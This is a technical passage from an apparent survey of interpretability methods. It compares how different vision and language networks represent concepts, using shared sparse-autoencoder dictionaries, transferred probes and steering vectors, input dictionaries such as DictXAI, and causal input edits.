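Each network $i$ has its own encoder, which turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into concept coefficients, and its own dictionary $D^{(i)}$, which turns coefficients back into activations. At every training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of all the networks:

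$$Z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)} \quad \text{for every network } j$$

The loss is the total reconstruction error. If network A's coefficient for concept 7 is high on striped images, the loss is lower when concept 7 in network B's dictionary represents what B's activations contain on those images. Dictionary vectors can differ in length between networks, so the networks can have layers of different sizes.

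Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 concepts on the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet images. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three. A concept can be equally frequent in each network without being active on the same patches, so they also measured co-firing, the share of a concept's activations in one network that coincide with activations in both others. Co-firing was between 50% and 80% for roughly the first 100 concepts, ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, and declined for lower-ranked concepts. The overall figures were 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

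They report that concepts with more co-firing were also more important, with a correlation of 0.63. Importance here is how much a concept contributes to the reconstruction, not to a prediction. Some correlation was to be expected, because a concept that is active more often has more opportunities to co-fire and also a higher average coefficient.

The method also finds concepts that are active mostly in one network. Some concepts active only in DINOv2 responded to perspective, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point.

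To see whether joint training changes the concepts, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each network and paired its vectors with those of the shared dictionary. These are the shares of concepts with a cosine similarity above 0.5:

| Network | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| ViT | 38% |
| DINOv2 | 26% |
| SigLIP | 23% |
| Random vectors | 0% |

Most of the shared dictionary therefore differs from what a user would find by studying one network alone. Differences between random seeds probably explain only part of this. Choi and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.75 between DINOv2 dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds. For the shared dictionary, where only 26% of pairs exceed 0.5, the average can't be higher than 0.63. The two studies used different training methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that joint training changes which concepts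 appear. Thasarathan and colleagues think joint training discovers shared concepts that separate training misses. The result could also mean that the joint loss blends several concepts of one network to fit the others.

Dictionaries of this kind can also compare a network with its fine-tuned version. According to Thasarathan and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained one, which they called a crosscoder, on a model's states before and after fine-tuning. This problem is easier than the one Thasarathan and colleagues address, because the layers correspond and the two versions of the model differ less.

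### Forcing the networks to select the same concepts

Nothing in the universal SAE requires two networks to activate the same concepts for the same image. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, add this requirement. Their encoders first compute a score $h^s$ for every concept in each network $s$. SPARC adds up the scores across networks, selects the $k$ concepts with the highest totals, and sets all other coefficients to zero in every network:

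$$I = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s,\; k\Big) \qquad\qquad z^s = \text{ReLU}(h^s) \text{ on } I, \text{ and } 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and the concepts are stripes, grass and wheels. If the scores are (5, 4, 0) in network A and (1, 4, 0) in network B, selecting separately for each network would give stripes for A and grass for B. The totals are (6, 8, 0), so SPARC selects grass for both, which leaves stripes, A's strongest concept, out of A's description.

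The loss also includes cross-reconstruction, which rebuilds each network's activations from every other network's coefficients. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied SPARC to DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, which received the captions. They used 8,192 concepts, with 64 selected per input.

To measure alignment, they took the 50 images with the highest coefficients for a concept in each network and counted the labels that people had given those images. For each label $i$, this gives a count $p_i$ in one network and $q_i$ in the other. The overlap is the sum of the smaller counts divided by the sum of the larger ones:

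$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)}$$

If one network's top images have 40 "zebra" and 20 "grass" labels and the other's have 30 of each, the overlap is 50/70, or 0.71. The average overlap depended mostly on the shared selection:

| Method | Shared selection | Cross-reconstruction | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| SPARC variant | yes | no | 0.73 |
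| SPARC variant | no | yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | no | no | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | no | yes | 0.22 |

The second row shows that a high overlap is weak evidence that a concept has the same meaning in every network. In that variant, no part of the loss encourages shared meaning, yet the overlap is already 0.73. With 64 of 8,192 concepts selected per image, an average concept is available for only 0.8% of images, and these are the same images in every network. Each network's top 50 images for a concept come from this small pool, so the labels will tend to overlap whatever the concept does inside each network.

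Cross-reconstruction is a more demanding test. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Between different networks, SPARC averaged 0.51 and the universal SAE 0.29, though the universal SAE was built for image networks and here also had to handle text. SPARC's score may also be too high. When it reconstructs DINOv2's activations from CLIP's coefficients, DINOv2's activations have already helped determine which coefficients are non-zero, so the input contains some information about the activations being reconstructed.

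### Sharing the dictionary vectors themselves

In both of these methods, the networks share an index while each keeps its own dictionary vectors. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, aim for a single set of vectors. They first convert every network's activations to 768 numbers with a fixed random projection, then pass them all through one encoder. A gate $g_k$ between 0 and 1 divides each concept's coefficient between a shared dictionary and a private one for each network:

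$$a'_i \approx (z_i \odot g)\, D^{\text{shared}} + (z_i \odot (1-g))\, D_i^{\text{private}}$$

Here $a'_i$ is the projected activation of network $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $g_k = 0.9$, nine tenths of concept $k$'s coefficient goes to the shared dictionary. The loss is lower when the reconstruction is accurate both overall and from the shared part alone, when the shared coefficients for the same image are similar across networks, and when the gates are close to 0 or 1.

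For the same three image networks that Thasarathan and colleagues used, the full reconstruction had an $R^2$ of 0.60. The shared part alone reached 0.54 and the private parts 0.11. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with the cross-network results they measured on these networks for the universal SAE (0.20) and SPARC (0.41). They acknowledge that the measures aren't the same. The 0.54 comes from encoding a network's activations and rebuilding those same activations, while the other two figures come from the harder task of rebuilding one network's activations from another's coefficients.

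A high $R^2$ for the shared part also doesn't show that the networks use the same vectors. A dictionary of 6,144 vectors could include some used mainly by the ViT and others used mainly by DINOv2. Zhu and Luo's retrieval test is more informative. They took an image's shared reconstruction in one network and looked for the most similar shared reconstruction in another. With four networks and 5,000 images, the closest match came from the same image about 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The dictionary therefore aligns the networks to some extent, but such a low rate is hard to reconcile with each concept meaning the same thing in every network.

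They also extended the dictionary to CLIP, which was not used in the training. They kept the encoder and the shared vectors fixed and trained a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared part then reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5. This is useful for adding a new network later, although an adapter trained for the purpose shows only that a translation exists.

What counts as shared depends on which networks are included. When Zhu and Luo added SigLIP to a group of the ViT, DINOv2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the shared $R^2$ fell from about 0.59 to 0.55 and the private $R^2$ rose from about 0.12 to 0.16. The split between shared and private also depends on the weights in the loss, and they know of no principled way to choose them. A statement such as "90% of this network's concepts are shared" would therefore reflect the training settings as well as the network.

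### Carrying directions between language models

Researchers who work on language models often skip the dictionary and translate individual directions. They run the same texts through models A and B, then fit a map between the two layers, usually a matrix plus a constant:

$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b$$

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses such maps to move SAEs, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. A probe, like a classifier CAV, is a direction that detects a concept, and a steering vector is a direction that a user adds to the activations to change what the model writes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moves steering vectors from small models to large ones. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses concepts from published SAEs for the language model Gemma to steer GPT-2,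 Qwen and Llama. The steering worked well in certain layers with some of its translation methods, but the results varied greatly between models and layers.

A direction needs a different translation depending on its use. A steering vector is a change in activations, so it goes forward through the map as $M_{A \to B}\,v$, and the constant cancels. A probe $w$ is a set of weights, and one can find its counterpart by writing A's activations in terms of B's:

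$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, h_B + b') = (M_{B \to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe therefore needs the transpose of the map in the other direction. The same distinction between amounts and rates explains why mean-difference CAVs remained consistent under a change of coordinates and classifier CAVs did not.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both translations on three models from different developers: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used one layer slightly before the middle of each model and fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. They then translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, for 12 cases in total.

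For probes, they measured how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 50%. If the target model's own probe manages 97% and the carried one 90%, the carried probe keeps 40/47, or 85%, of the performance above chance. For steering, they carried the mean difference and compared its effect with that of the target's own mean difference. Stronger pushes have larger effects, so they compared all directions at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They repeated the test with a third concept, "unknown", for questions that a model can't answer correctly:

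| Concepts | Performance kept by the probe | Effect kept by the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment (12 cases) | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| "Unknown" (6 cases) | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The probe kept more than the mean difference did in 11 of the first 12 cases. But Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing, and nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by these rules. Sentiment counted as shared for both the probe and the mean difference when carried from LLaMA to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. In one other case, only the probe's result counted as shared.

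Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They captured 48–70% of the variation in neutral texts but only 13–47% in the texts about the concepts. The probe scores are also close to their ceiling, which makes differences look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes kept 65–79%, and their lead held in nine cases instead of 11. The evidence therefore weakly suggests that, at least among these three models, detecting a concept carries over more reliably than steering with it.

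TCAV scores a concept by how it affects a model's output. Even if two models' "truthful" probes matched well, moving along the probe direction in each model might not change both models' answers to the same extent.

Such maps can also connect different types of model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses one set of words to fit a rotation between two models' concept vectors, then uses the rotation to steer the second model towards words outside that set. The paper applies the same approach to image classifiers.

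### What a shared index proves

Two networks can activate a concept on exactly the same images and still use it differently. Suppose that concept 7, "stripes", has a coefficient of 3 in both networks for a zebra photograph, and that both heads are linear:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of "stripes" | 3 | 3 |
| Dictionary vector | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient of the "zebra" logit | (2, 0) | (2, −1) |
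| Effect of one unit of "stripes" | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit | 6 | 0 |

If the coefficients agree like this on every image, co-firing is 100% and the overlap of the top images is 1. Yet removing the stripes would lower the "zebra" logit by 6 in A and leave it unchanged in B. A shared index can show that two layers contain the same information, but finding out what each network does with that information still requires the gradient or the head.

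A shared dictionary makes that second step easier. The coefficient times the dictionary vector is an amount of activation, like the mean difference before rescaling, so its product with the gradient doesn't depend on the network's coordinates. If the heads are nonlinear, a user can subtract this amount from the activations and rerun each head.

Published work on shared dictionaries only partly shows how classifiers use the shared concepts. DINOv2 and SigLIP have no "zebra" logit, so Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on top of them. They found that keeping only the ten most influential shared concepts gave the same prediction as the full reconstruction for 62–88% of images. This result describes how the added classifier uses the concepts, but a company's finished product would have its own head, which might use them differently.

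The same concept index may not stand for the same property in each network. A universal SAE matches concept 7 in network A to whatever network B's activations contain when concept 7 is active in A. If most striped patches in the training images also show grass, concept 7 could represent mainly stripes in A and mainly grass in B, while the SAE still reconstructs each network's activations well from the other's. Testing both networks on images of striped shirts and empty lawns would reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of that test.

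Thasarathan and colleagues partly check for this by generating an image for each network that activates the same concept as strongly as possible. For simple concepts such as curves, the images for DINOv2 showed the pattern at a much larger scale than the other networks' images did. For "brown grass", the images for some networks also contained birds, although the concept's heatmaps highlighted only grass.

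### Choices that remain

All three shared dictionaries for image networks use activations from the end of the network. This is convenient, but Raghu and colleagues found no close counterpart in a ResNet for the last layers of a transformer. To build a dictionary for middle layers, researchers would have to decide which layers to pair, and RSVC's results for DINO and MAE suggest checking several pairs instead of matching layers by number.

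The training data limits which concepts a dictionary can contain. Thasarathan and colleagues used ImageNet, as did Zhu and Luo, while Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used Open Images. Both are collections of everyday photographs, so a dictionary trained on either is unlikely to have a concept for an atypical pigment network. A user comparing melanoma classifiers would have to train one on skin images. The language-model maps have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral ones.

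Dictionary size also matters because larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. In SPARC, adding concepts improved reconstruction between networks with the shared selection but worsened it without, so dictionary size can change which method looks best. A comparison should hold at two or three sizes before anyone relies on it.

A similarity score needs the same kind of baseline as a comparison of TCAV scores. Here, that means running the whole method on two networks with the same architecture, each trained from scratch.

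## Defining concepts in the input instead of in a layer

A shared dictionary matches concepts between hidden layers, so its results still depend on which layers and networks were used to build it. Two other approaches define the concept in the input, outside the network. One describes each input as a mixture of fixed patterns and calculates how much each pattern contributed to the output. The other changes the concept in the input, for example by adding glasses to a face, and records how the output changes. Both approaches use the same concept for every network, whatever its architecture.

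### Describing the input with a dictionary

The oldest dictionaries of input patterns come from signal processing. A Fourier transform rewrites an image or a sound as a sum of waves that each span the whole input. A wavelet transform uses short waves, each with its own position and scale. Some attribution methods assign importance to these waves instead of to pixels. DFT-LRP uses a Fourier transform, while WAM and CartoonX use wavelets. Schnake and colleagues mention a Fourier explanation that revealed an image model was sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges. A heatmap of pixels would hardly show this sensitivity.

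But the transform fixes the list of patterns, so a user who cares about heartbeats or bacteria can't add patterns for them. Schnake and colleagues' method, DictXAI, accepts any list of patterns that are each the same size as the input. They call each pattern $d_j$ an atom. There can be more atoms than pixels, and the atoms can overlap.

The method first looks for a sparse code, a set of coefficients $\alpha_j$ that rebuilds the input $x$ from few atoms:

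$$\min_\alpha \; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^K \alpha_j d_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^K |\alpha_j|$$

This is the same trade-off a sparse autoencoder makes, but here the software solves it separately for each input instead of training an encoder, and does so without using the network under test.

The rebuilt input is only approximate, and the network might respond to it differently. DictXAI therefore adds a residual atom, $d_0$, which contains whatever the other atoms missed:

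$$d_0 = x - \sum_{j=1}^K \alpha_j d_j \qquad\qquad f(x) = f\Big(d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^K \alpha_j d_j\Big)$$

Here $f$ stands for the whole model, from input to output. The second equation is exact, so the explanation concerns the original prediction.

The last step divides the prediction among the atoms. Existing attribution rules can do this, and Schnake and colleagues give formulas for three of them:

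$$\text{Occlusion:}\quad R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$$

$$\text{Integrated gradients:}\quad R_j = \int_0^1 \alpha_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_j}(t\alpha)\, dt$$

$$\text{Relevance propagation:}\quad R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j d_{j,i}}{x_i}\, R_i$$

Occlusion removes one atom from the input and reruns the model. Integrated gradients increases all the coefficients together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. Relevance propagation starts from ordinary pixel attributions, $R_i$, and divides each one among the atoms in proportion to what they contributed to that pixel.

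### The same atoms in two models

Suppose an image has three pixels, $x = (3, 3, 4)$, and the dictionary has a "stripe" atom, $d_1 = (1, 1, 0)$, and a "dot" atom, $d_2 = (0, 0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 2$, both coefficients are 2. The penalty keeps them below the 3 and 4 that would rebuild the image exactly, which leaves a residual of $(1, 1, 2)$.

Now take two models. The first adds two pixels, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and gives 6 for this image. The second multiplies two pixels, $g(x) = x_1 x_3$, and gives 12. Removing the stripe turns the image into (1, 1, 4) for both models, so $f$ falls to 2 and $g$ to 4. The complete results are:

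| Atom | $f$, occlusion | $f$, integrated gradients | $g$, occlusion | $g$, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Dot | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Residual | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 22 | 12 |

Each row refers to the same pattern in the same image for both models. Nobody had to choose a layer, fit a direction or match one model's concepts to the other's.

A comparison needs one attribution rule and one scale for both models, because the result depends on each choice. With integrated gradients, the stripe scores 4 in both models, but this is two thirds of $f$'s output and one third of $g$'s. With occlusion, the stripe's absolute score is twice as large for $g$ as for $f$. The comparison should also report the residual's share, because the named atoms don't account for five twelfths of $g$'s output.

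Occlusion and integrated gradients would pass the disguised-copy test exactly, because they depend only on the function the model computes. Relevance propagation is riskier for comparisons because it works backwards through the layers, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores.

### What the DictXAI experiments tested

Schnake and colleagues state that defining concepts in the input allows direct comparisons between architectures, but they make no such comparison in their experiments. They explain one small convolutional network for digits, one network for electrocardiograms, and a formula for the similarity of two chemical spectra. They base the claim on how the concepts are constructed, as in the example above. This is a good argument that the atoms mean the same thing for every model, but it doesn't show how informative or stable the scores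 would be for, say, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

The experiment with digits tested whether the atoms can isolate a shortcut. Schnake and colleagues took 5,000 handwritten digits and added a watermark to every 6 in the training images, so that a network could recognise a 6 by its watermark. They used three kinds of watermark, trained five copies of the network for each, and learned a dictionary of 400 atoms from the contaminated images. They then ranked the atoms by how much their heatmaps overlapped the watermark, subtracted the highest-ranked ones from the images and retrained. (The main text describes training networks from scratch, while the supplement describes fine-tuning the original ones.) In the final test, the watermark was equally likely to appear on any digit.

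| Watermark | Atoms removed at best accuracy | Pixels removed at best accuracy, with relevance propagation | Gap between DictXAI and training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

Removing about 11, 23 and 4 atoms was enough to get almost the same accuracy as with clean data. The Fourier and wavelet methods did much worse. For the stripe and the dotted line, they didn't improve on the original network, and the images they produced were visibly distorted.

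This is good evidence that a learned dictionary can separate a watermark from a digit. It is weaker evidence that a person would find the watermark, because the ranking used a mask of the watermark's true position, which someone searching for an unknown shortcut would not have. The percentages also come from whichever amount of removal gave the best test accuracy, which makes every method in the comparison look better than it should.

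The electrocardiogram example is a more convincing explanation. The network classified the QRS complex, the spike in each heartbeat, as narrow (85 milliseconds or less) or wide (105 or more), with 95% accuracy. The dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms of known position and width, and each 10-second recording could use up to 150 of them. A heatmap of the raw signal mostly highlighted its tallest parts. The dictionary waveforms suggested, more specifically, that the network detected wide complexes and classified a recording as narrow when it found none.

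If so, noise that hides the complexes should push the answer towards "narrow". Schnake and colleagues added noise and found this at moderate levels, although the trend reversed when the noise became extreme. The explanation had led to a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction matters clinically, because a poor recording could conceal a dangerous heartbeat. With the same atoms, a hospital could check a second network for the same weakness. (It would have to convert the units. An atom's width, measured at half its height, is only about half the duration a doctor would report.)

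In the third case, the atoms were real measurements. Schnake and colleagues grew 23 microbes separately and recorded 48 mass spectra of each, which gave 1,104 atoms. They explained why a formula scored two mixtures of microbes as similar. On the raw spectra, much of the similarity came from pairs of microbes that the mixtures didn't share. After a filter removed the background, nearly all of the similarity came from microbes present in both. This experiment comes closest of the three to comparing models, because it applies one dictionary to two versions of the formula.

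### Limits of input dictionaries

Atoms work well when experts already think in terms of waveforms or microbes, but they are harder to apply to photographs. Schnake and colleagues also built a dictionary of Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel bars with a known angle, size and position. Although it contained 10,001 atoms for images of only 28 by 28 pixels, its reconstruction error was almost twice that of 800 learned atoms. A user could add up the scores of all the horizontal bars, but "striped" would have to cover bars of every angle, and no sum of bar scores would measure "female" or "doctor". Learned atoms fit the images better, but someone has to look at each one and decide what it shows. The method also can't yet handle raw text or images of varying size.

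Overlapping atoms cause a further problem, because the sparse code may not be unique. Take a white square of two by two pixels. It is the sum of a left column and a right column, but also of a top row and a bottom row. The four atoms have equal lengths and both codes use two of them, so the sparse coding formula gives no reason to prefer either. The choice affects the explanation. For a model that adds the two pixels on the left, occlusion gives:

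| Code | Scores |
|---|---|
| Columns | left 2, right 0 |
| Rows | top 1, bottom 1 |

The first code shows that the model uses only the left side, but the second doesn't. A standard condition called general position rules out such ties, but this dictionary doesn't satisfy it. Even when the code is unique, nearly identical atoms can make it unstable. Neighbouring waveforms in a dictionary of 300,000 are bound to be very similar, so adding up the scores for a range of widths is safer than interpreting a single atom.

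When comparing models, the user should compute the code once per input and reuse it for every network. Two identical models will then get identical scores, at least with occlusion or integrated gradients. The choice of code can still determine whether a real difference between two models appears in the scores.

### Changing the concept and recording the output

For concepts such as "female", it makes more sense to change the input than to decompose it. Goyal and colleagues defined the quantity to measure in 2019 and called it the causal concept effect (CaCE):

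$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

The notation $do(C = 1)$ means setting the concept to "present" and leaving everything else unchanged. By contrast, images selected because they already have the concept may also differ from images without it in other ways. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, one would ideally replace each male doctor in the photographs with a woman in the same clothes and position.

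The difference from TCAV is easiest to see for one image $x$ and its edited version $x'$. With the network cut at layer $l$ as before,

$$\text{logit}_k(x') - \text{logit}_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x')) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \approx \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot \big(f_l(x') - f_l(x)\big)$$

The first equality holds at every layer, so an edit has one effect per network rather than one per layer. The approximation holds for small edits. TCAV uses the same gradient but replaces the last factor, the change that the edit causes in this image's activations, with the CAV, which is the same for all images, and keeps only the sign of the result. The two methods can disagree if the CAV points in the wrong direction, if the actual change is too large for the gradient to predict its effect, or if the effect is in the expected direction but tiny.

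Goyal and colleagues could measure the true effect exactly for their coloured bars, because they drew the bars themselves. They also tried two estimates based on a variational autoencoder, an image generator that they trained with a control for the concept. One estimate generated both images of each pair, and the other edited an existing image. They repeated the test with different proportions of red bars among the horizontal and vertical ones:

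| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Both images generated | Existing image edited | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The TCAV column is on a different scale from the others, so a 1.00 next to a 0.58 doesn't show that TCAV overestimated the effect. In the first row, though, TCAV again gave a high score to a colour that the network ignored. An estimate can also depend heavily on how the generator is used. In the last row, one version was close to the truth and the other missed almost the whole effect.

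Goyal and colleagues also compared a few architectures on coloured digits, and found that a very deep ResNet responded more to the colours than a shallow ResNet or a simple convolutional network did. The most useful evidence of this kind for images since 2019 is probably Rahman and colleagues' audit of melanoma classifiers. In that audit, concept rankings based on image edits were far more consistent across classifiers than TCAV's rankings were.

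### Editing faces

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, apply the idea to photographs of celebrities. Their framework has three parts: the classifier, an image generator, and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. Instead of an average change, they compute the probability of sufficiency. For adding a concept $C$, this is

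$$P\big(\hat{y}_{do(C=1)} = 1 \mid C = 0,\; \hat{y} = 0\big)$$

In words, they take the images that lack the concept and that the classifier rejects, add the concept, and ask how often the classifier changes its answer. They applied this to a ResNet-50 that labels faces as attractive or not, and computed TCAV scores for the same network at a late layer. Both sets of results below cover only faces that the classifier had rejected. The answer changes are for faces labelled as young, while the TCAV scores include all ages:

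| Change | Women, answer changes | Women, TCAV | Men, answer changes | Men, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 | 0.011 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.646 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.714 |
| Add stubble | 0.139 | 0.256 | 0.117 | 0.251 |

Both numbers for women in the first row could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. A step towards arched eyebrows could raise the "attractive" logit in nearly every image but push very few of them over the threshold. The numbers in the second row are harder to reconcile. According to TCAV, a step away from arched eyebrows almost never raises the logit, yet removing them changed the answer to "attractive" for 21% of the young men.

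Bjøru and colleagues think that correlated concepts may have distorted the TCAV scores, which is plausible, but the generator may also be at fault. Strangely, adding stubble made 14% of the young women "attractive". They acknowledge that the generator learned only two ages, "young" and "old", so it can make an older-looking face younger when it is supposed to change something else. A simple control would be to run each photograph through the generator with no concept changed and count how often the answer still changes.

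The causal model also raises the question of what else should change along with the concept. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had rejected, adding makeup alone changed the answer with a probability of 0.353. When the makeup could also change how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows looked, the probability was 0.410. Both numbers are correct, but a comparison between two networks has to use the same kind of change for both.

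### Editing texts for five language models

The clearest comparison across architectures is *LIBERTy* (2026), in which Toker, Calderon and colleagues tested five language models of different designs on the same edited texts. They defined a causal model for each of three tasks, such as judging job applicants from a personal statement. To produce a text, they drew a value for each concept, added a fictional author and an outline, and had GPT-4o write it. To edit the text, they changed one concept, updated any concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write it again with the same author and outline.

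They then measured each model's sensitivity, the total absolute change in its class probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2. The first three columns of numbers below come from a task in which the models predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work:

| Model | Use | Race | Gender | Age | Gender, job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | fine-tuned | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.432 |
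| T5 | fine-tuned | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.398 |
| Qwen-2.5 | fine-tuned | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 0.361 |
| Llama-3.1 | no training on the task | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | no training on the task | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.208 |
| Effect in the causal model | | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 0.369 |

These numbers have a common scale and refer to the same pairs of texts, unlike TCAV scores from five architectures. A user could reasonably conclude that Qwen-2.5 responded more to gender than T5 did in the task about nurses.

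The results are harder to interpret. Toker and colleagues suggest that the two models without task training respond less to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to. Yet GPT-4o had the highest sensitivity to race of all five models in the task about nurses. Llama's three scores in that task are almost identical, so other explanations, such as a general response to any rewritten text, seem at least as likely. In the task about job applicants, "gender" also includes its consequences. The causal model for that task has gender affecting an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience, so a model that judged education alone would still appear sensitive to gender.

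Toker and colleagues also used the measured effects to check other explanation methods. One combined TCAV with Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit. In the two cases they list, only one of its top three concepts was among the three with the largest effects. Asking a language model to edit the finished text didn't work well either. The resulting explanations ordered pairs of changes correctly 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Searching for a similar existing text that had the desired concept reached 74%. Toker and colleagues think the edits failed because they followed the language model's assumptions about what should change, rather than the process that had produced the texts.

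### Separating the concept from the edit

Even a careful edit changes more than the concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that the model responds strongly to gender.

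Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The share matters because a small Llama model changed its answers more often when paraphrases altered more words. On one task, the rate rose from 6% to 14%. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. The edits had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, and none of those five concerned gender.

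That study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects, and a paraphrase can itself change the meaning slightly. But the method can detect a large effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the small model's answers.

Keeping the sign of each change also helps, because random responses to wording tend to cancel out in an average and leave any consistent bias visible. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in thousands of biographies of professors and nurses and recorded how strongly two Qwen3 models favoured "professor". Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. Both effects are real but small compared with the variation in log-odds between biographies, which had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. In the larger model, the swap changed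 the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a different correction in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score language models' answers during training. When a language model rewrites an answer to sound more positive, it often corrects the spelling too. Suppose a positive tone adds 1 to the reward and correct spelling adds 2. A negative answer with spelling mistakes scores 0 and its positive rewrite scores 3, so tone appears to add 3. Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the answer a second time, back to a negative tone. The spelling stays correct, so this version scores 2, and the difference between the two rewrites is 1, the true effect of tone.

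They prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the concept's effect without interacting with it. Spelling corrections probably meet the first assumption. A generator that adds or removes wrinkles whenever it adds or removes grey hair violates it, so rewriting twice would not separate the effect of grey hair from that of wrinkles.

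If an edit meant to change a concept also brightens the image, both networks still receive the same image, so the comparison is a fair test of how they respond to that edit. But one network may respond to the brightness and the other to the concept. To attribute a response to the concept, a user needs to run a control edit for each likely side effect through both networks.

### What happens inside the network

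Neither approach shows how a network represents a concept, and Toker and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim this for their benchmark. In Goyal and colleagues' first example, recolouring the bars had no effect on the output, but the network's hidden layers could still encode the colour. If a developer later fine-tuned that network for a task where colour was useful, colour could quickly start to affect the output. To check beforehand whether the hidden layers encode colour, the developer would have to fit a classifier to their activations.

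An edit can establish that a melanoma classifier responds to a timestamp, and a dictionary can help remove the timestamp from the training images. But a repair that penalizes the network's sensitivity to the timestamp, like the one Pahde and colleagues used, needs a direction in a layer. A developer can use edits to decide which networks need the repair, fit a separate CAV in each of them, and then repeat the same edits to check whether the repair worked.
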